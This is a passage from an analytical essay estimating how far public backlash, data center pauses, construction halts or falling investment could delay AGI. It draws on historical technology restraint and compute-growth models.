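The sums are large, but Korzekwa mainly doubts that anyone who held back could have kept much of the benefit. A company that cooled the planet couldn't charge everyone who benefited, whereas an AI company charges its customers directly. These cases are therefore weaker precedents for AI than their dollar values suggest.

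Grace thinks economic forces are often weaker than people assume, even when nobody opposes a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mold killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until 1939. Such neglect is unlikely to delay AGI while companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI.

### Features of lasting restraint

Five features might make restraint last. The table gives a judgment of how far each technology had them when opposition was strongest.

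| Technology | Few large sites | Good substitutes | Weak military value | Modest profit | Slow improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Restraint lasted* | | | | | |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| GM crops in Europe | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Human cloning | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Restraint failed or faded* | | | | | |
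| IVF | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Recombinant DNA | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Fracking | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| **Frontier AI** | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |

Of the five features, slow improvement best separates the two groups. Opponents of IVF and fracking faced technologies that worked better every year, while reactors became more expensive and Concorde barely changed. The number of sites matters less, since a cloning laboratory can be small and GM maize grows on ordinary farms. But seven cases are too few to test five features properly, especially when the outcomes were known before anyone chose the features.

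Frontier AI clearly has one of the five. Developers train their models in very large data centers, on chips that come almost entirely from one company, so governments know where to look. This helps governments only until a model is finished, because its owner or a thief can then copy it.

A country that stopped training new AI models would have a partial substitute, just as Germany could burn more coal and Europe could import soybeans. Most businesses could continue with today's AI and human staff. But nothing else offers what developers promise from AGI, such as rapid progress in science and medicine.

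The prospect of profit makes restraint on AI less likely, even though OpenAI still loses money, because investors have seen how fast revenue can grow. A comment on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* points out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later. A nuclear plant takes far longer to pay for itself, so its owners have less profit to show politicians who are considering stopping it.

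AI also improves too quickly for opponents to rely on disappointment with the technology. Concorde's critics could point to the same expensive plane for decades, while critics who call an AI model unreliable may face a much better one a few months later. But fast improvement can also increase fear, as it did among AI researchers in 2026.

None of the seven technologies in the table had much military value, so nuclear weapons are a better guide to its effect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes how great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race after the Second World War but failed to prevent one. The United States kept its weapons while its civilian nuclear industry stalled. But other states abandoned many weapons programs, so military value doesn't make restraint impossible. Governments already treat AI as a source of military power, so they would probably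 want assurances about their rivals before giving it up.

Maas lists other features that helped hold back past technologies: long projects with no profitable product along the way, control by a single institution, and public aversion. In 2022 he thought all of them were weak or absent in AI. Public aversion is now much stronger, but AI companies sell products at every stage and no single institution controls the field.

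### One success may be enough

Nuclear power is a poor comparison for AGI because the nuclear industry needs many plants, while AGI may need only one successful developer. If opponents stop nine in ten planned reactors, the country loses nine-tenths of the electricity they would have produced. But if ten developers could each build AGI, and opponents have an independent 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all ten is only about 35%. Korzekwa similarly argues that two nuclear plants are about twice as risky as one, but a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world.

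A national law or a chip shortage could affect all developers, so their chances are not really independent. Countries with looser rules may also depend on the country that holds back. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* notes that Russia and China relaxed their rules during the pandemic and approved vaccines before Western countries, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

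Like AGI, human cloning needs only one success, which makes it a closer parallel than nuclear power in this respect. But cloning has stayed out of reach largely because few capable people want to try, whereas many of the world's richest companies are trying to build AGI.

AI would also be harder to police than a reactor. Korzekwa points out that anyone can see a nuclear plant going up, but a data center that trains an AI may look much like one that updates a search engine. Stopping sales may not stop development, because an AI company can develop a stronger model privately, whereas reactor builders needed to keep building to improve.

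AGI is in one way easier to delay than nuclear power, because nobody yet knows how to build it. Engineers knew how to build a working reactor before most of the public turned against nuclear power. If the remaining AGI research needs much more compute, a backlash that limited the supply of compute could slow every developer without shutting any of them down.

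## How long a delay would restricted resources cause?

The state pauses that governors have promised for 2027 would probably delay AGI by a few weeks at most. A two-year national halt to data center construction, or a long fall in investment, could delay it by one to two and a half years. These estimates come from a simple model that links AI progress to compute growth, and they depend heavily on its assumption that better training methods also need more compute.

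### From compute to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure progress by the time horizon: the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. METR found that the horizon for software tasks at a 50% success rate doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Compute also grew at a steady rate in those years. The model has four main quantities:

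- Y is the time horizon.
- C is the compute that a developer uses for training.
- E is the compute that it uses for experiments.
- A is the quality of its algorithms, expressed as a multiplier on training compute. If A doubles, the same chips can train a model that would once have needed twice as many.

The time horizon depends on A and C together through some function F:

Y = F(A × C)

Algorithms improve through experiments:

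dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, which is proportional to E^λ / A^β. That rate can stay steady only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. Writing g for a growth rate, this means

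g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

Suppose training and experiments keep the same shares of a developer's research compute, R. Both then grow at the rate g_R, and

g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Since horizons and compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been roughly constant. If it remains constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

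These growth rates are logarithmic, so compute that grows 2.5-fold a year has a rate of ln 2.5, or 0.92. Half that rate is 0.46, or growth of about 1.58-fold a year.

To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues used two families of models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores and fitted lines with a shared slope to 30 data points on a logarithmic scale. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation within the groups, and 94.9% after they adjusted for Meta having trained its small and large models on the same amount of text.

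They estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long if algorithms don't change. If the extra experiments also improve the algorithms as the model assumes, the horizon becomes nearly eight times as long.

The Llama and Qwen test supports only the first of those two figures. It holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show that more compute leads to better algorithms. Some separate evidence supports that link. Researchers at MIT compared an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. They found that switching to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of about 6 in a very small training run and 26 in a run 30 times larger. A developer without enough compute for large runs could overlook improvements like this.

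### A one-time loss and slower growth

Hostility can reduce compute in two ways. A wave of canceled projects might remove part of the supply once, after which growth continues at its old rate. If a developer loses a share f of its compute and the total normally grows by a factor G each year, the delay in years is

ln(1/(1 − f)) / ln(G)

If a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year (G = 2.5), losing 41% of it sets the developer back about seven months, and the delay persists. A 10% loss sets it back about six weeks, and a 50% loss sets it back nine months. Faster growth shortens the delay, so if compute grew fourfold a year, the 41% loss would set the developer back less than five months.

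The governors' pauses also cover 41% of planned US data center capacity, but planned projects contain no chips yet, so this is not 41% of frontier developers' compute. Under the formula, the 4% shortfall that Rystad expects at the end of 2029 would cause a delay of 16 days.

A single company could lose much more than the average company. Cleanview reports that all of OpenAI's planned projects are in states where the new governor supports a pause. Pauses in those states could push OpenAI out of the leading group, but they would delay AGI only until a competitor reached the same point.

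The formula assumes that algorithmic progress depends on compute, which lengthens the delays it gives. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies the value of training compute about 3.5-fold a year, with a very wide margin of error. If that continued no matter how much compute developers had, a 41% loss of compute would cause a delay of three months instead of seven. The Institute for Progress estimated that a 16-fold shortage of compute puts China only 13 months behind, while the formula gives three years. The gap is probably smaller than the formula predicts because Chinese developers can use algorithms that others used their own compute to discover.

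Slower growth sets developers back more than a one-time loss, because the gap keeps widening. If the logarithmic growth rate halves for five years, developers make only two and a half years of normal progress in that time, and the next milestone comes two and a half years late. At the end of the five years, they have about a tenth of the compute they would otherwise have had.

Slower growth in resources also delays distant milestones more than near ones. Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own 2025 spending forecast, in which growth slowed from about 2028. In the model, AI could do tasks that take a person a month with 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than without the slowdown. These dates are now mostly of historical interest because they extend a trend that ended in 2025, and METR thinks progress at Anthropic has sped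 up a great deal since then. But the pattern still holds, because a developer that is close to a milestone when growth slows has little left to do at the slower pace.

### Four scenarios

The table shows how long four scenarios would delay a milestone, depending on when it would otherwise have arrived. Each scenario assumes that the restriction begins in January 2027 and that compute would otherwise grow 2.5-fold a year. Where compute falls behind, the scenario also assumes that it later grows fourfold a year until it catches up, which is roughly the pace OpenAI and Anthropic managed in 2025.

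| Scenario | Milestone due January 2028 | Due January 2030 | Due January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pauses with relocation | almost no delay | 2 weeks | almost no delay |
| National building halt, 2027–2028 | 20 months | 12 months | 4 months |
| Fall in investment, 2027–2031 | 12 months | 28 months | 20 months |
| Slower growth in research staff, 2027–2031 | 1 month | 4 months | 6 months |

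*State pauses with relocation.* Several states pause new data centers for a year, and developers move some projects elsewhere. The estimate uses Rystad's 4% shortfall, which is slightly pessimistic here because it assumes pauses longer than a year. The estimate also assumes that frontier AI developers lose the same share of their compute as everyone else, although they could outbid other users. Rystad expects most of the late capacity to open by the end of 2030, so the delay disappears by then.

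*National building halt.* Congress stops all data center construction and upgrades for two years, as the Sanders bill would, and developers can't build abroad in time to make up for it. Developers' compute stays flat, so every later milestone would come 24 months late if growth then returned to 2.5-fold a year. If developers instead built faster to catch up, the delay would shrink to 12 months for a milestone due in January 2030 and disappear by the end of 2032.

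Catching up so quickly would require chipmakers to keep producing chips during the halt and store what they couldn't sell. Developers could then finish half-built data centers and fill them with the stored chips. They can sometimes build a data center in months, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus site in 122 days, but Epoch AI estimates that a very large power plant takes two to three years. If the halt led chipmakers to cancel their expansion plans, developers would also have to wait for chipmakers to get new factory equipment.

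During the halt, frontier developers could reduce the delay by taking compute from other users. A developer that doubled its share of the existing supply would recover about nine months of lost growth. Chinese developers could also keep building, so the halt could not delay AGI for longer than they would need to catch up.

A milder law might let developers finish the data centers already under construction and ban only new ones. Compute would then keep growing through most of the halt, and the shortage would come in 2029 and 2030, too late to affect a milestone due in 2028.

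If lenders and shareholders lost confidence and investment fell enough to halve the growth rate of compute for five years, milestones due in 2030 and 2032 would both be 30 months late, assuming companies did not build faster afterwards to catch up. Catching up would help the 2030 milestone very little, because most of its delay would build up before investment recovered.

If the growing size of projects would have slowed compute growth to twofold a year even without a crash, the same fall to 1.58-fold would cause a delay of 1.7 years instead of 2.5.

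*Slower growth in research staff.* This scenario needs a version of the model that includes people. Whitfill and colleagues replace experimental compute with a mixture of compute and researchers, L, so that

g_Y = γ × [(1 + (λ/β)(1 − α)) × g_R + (λ/β) × α × g_L]

where α is the weight of researchers in the mixture. They use estimates for OpenAI of 0.67 for α and 0.95 for λ/β, and its staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. On those figures, halving the growth of compute slows the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

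If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, as in the other scenarios, growth in staff accounts for about a fifth of progress. Stigma that halved the growth rate of the research workforce would therefore slow progress by about 10%, or six months over five years. Losing 30% of researchers all at once, with hiring then continuing as before, would delay progress by about two months. Both estimates assume that researchers are interchangeable. The delay could be longer if the best ones left first, or shorter if AI agents took over their work.

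### Where the model could be wrong

The largest omission from Whitfill and colleagues' model is AI that speeds up its own research without needing more compute. They leave this out deliberately and say the model holds only until such a feedback loop begins, which may be happening now. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use METR's report to estimate that AI now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If developers could make up work lost to a restriction at that speed, the seven-month delay would shrink to about four months. With a strong feedback loop, having fewer new data centers might barely slow them.

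But AI systems that do research also run on chips, and so do the experiments they design. Lifland and others account for this in the AI Futures Model, which predicts milestones from the full automation of coding to superintelligence (*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 2025). It combines human researchers, AI agents and experimental compute. In the model, extra coding labor becomes less useful when there isn't enough compute to test the results.

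The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the model, changed it in August 2026 to simulate the training of the leading AI model. Researchers can't benefit from a better training method until they have used it in a training run, which takes compute. The change made very rapid progress less likely in its simulations, and lets the project estimate the effect of policies that reduce compute.

Some runs of the model produce much longer delays than the scenarios above. In one, which used older forecasts than the project uses now, a developer's compute permanently stopped growing at the start of 2027, and full automation of coding came in 2039 instead of 2030. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, the delay was only about a year, because the developer already had most of the compute it needed.

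Another run compared a developer whose compute stayed fixed with one that lost nine-tenths of its compute and then stayed at that level. The second took about six times as long to get from one milestone to the next, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. The delay formula gives a delay of only two and a half years for the same loss, because it assumes that growth resumes afterward, whereas in this run it never does. A permanent cap on compute could therefore delay AGI by many years, even though a two-year halt would delay it by two years at most.

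Neither model treats data as a separate resource. Lifland thinks including it would lengthen his forecasts a bit, at least if synthetic data proves unreliable. As a rough estimate, if a ban on training without consent left developers with worse text, so that they needed twice as much compute to get the same result, Whitfill and colleagues' model implies a delay of about five months. Nobody knows whether they would need twice as much, and the estimate leaves out the time needed to negotiate licenses.

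Developers can also move compute from customers to research. About 40% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to serving customers. Moving all of that compute to research would have made up for a 41% loss almost exactly, but Anthropic would have had nothing left to sell. Moving half would have offset nearly four months of delay. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that after growth in their total compute slowed, frontier developers could keep increasing the size of their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by shifting compute toward training.

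These estimates of the delay may be too low, because the lines that Whitfill and colleagues fitted to the Llama and Qwen results flatten slightly at the top. Each further increase in compute may therefore bring a smaller gain. When they allowed for this, the slowdown in OpenAI's spending forecast delayed AI's ability to do week-long tasks by seven years instead of two. But they had results from only two families of models, so the flattening may not be real.

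### Delays compared with AGI forecasts

As of late 2026, forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by more than 20 years, partly because they define AGI differently. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compares several of these forecasts. The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May, and their median forecast was 2050. The survey's definition requires AI to outperform the top tenth of specialists in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

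Lifland and colleagues expect that in 2027 AI will be good enough for a company to prefer it to the world's best human researchers. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi agrees that forecasts should move earlier but puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

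| Forecast | Milestone | Date | Does it allow for political restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State of AI Report 2026* | AGI, undefined | 2027 | Unclear |
| Lifland and colleagues | Better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 | No, it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown |
| thezvi | AI research fully automated | Just under 50% chance in 2027 | No, a pause would make it later |
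| Forecasting Research Institute panel | Better than the top tenth of specialists in 90% of non-physical work | Median of 2050 | Possibly, but it gives no separate figure |

The earliest forecasts mostly leave politics out. Until August, it was unclear whether the AI Futures Project's forecasts included government intervention. Its supporting documents implied that they did, but some of its forecasters had assumed that they did not. All of its forecasts now assume that developers move as fast as technically feasible. Anyone who expects a serious backlash would therefore need to add a delay to these dates, but adding one to the panel's median might count the same delay twice.

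Axios' *First look* (2026) describes another scenario that includes political restriction, the AI Futures Project's July proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. The proposal is a recommendation to governments and companies, not a forecast, but it shows that the project's members think deliberate policy could achieve a longer delay than in any of the four scenarios.

Most of the delays in those scenarios are smaller than recent revisions to the forecasts. The first version of the AI Futures Model, in December 2025, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Three months later, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August he gave only a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029, and by November he thought it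 likely in 2027. A two-year halt to construction would do little more than cancel out a year of such revisions.

Forecasters have mostly underestimated recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts were closer but still too slow. This is a reason to suspect that the panel's median of 2050 is too late, especially since its members answered months before METR's report on Anthropic. The earliest dates may still be too early, because 18 months of fast progress can't rule out a later obstacle.

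The effect of a restriction depends on when AGI would otherwise arrive. A temporary halt would matter most if that is between about 2028 and 2031, after the shortage of compute begins and before new construction makes up for it. If AGI arrives in 2027, state pauses will come too late to affect it, and if it arrives around 2050, developers will have had decades to recover from a temporary halt.
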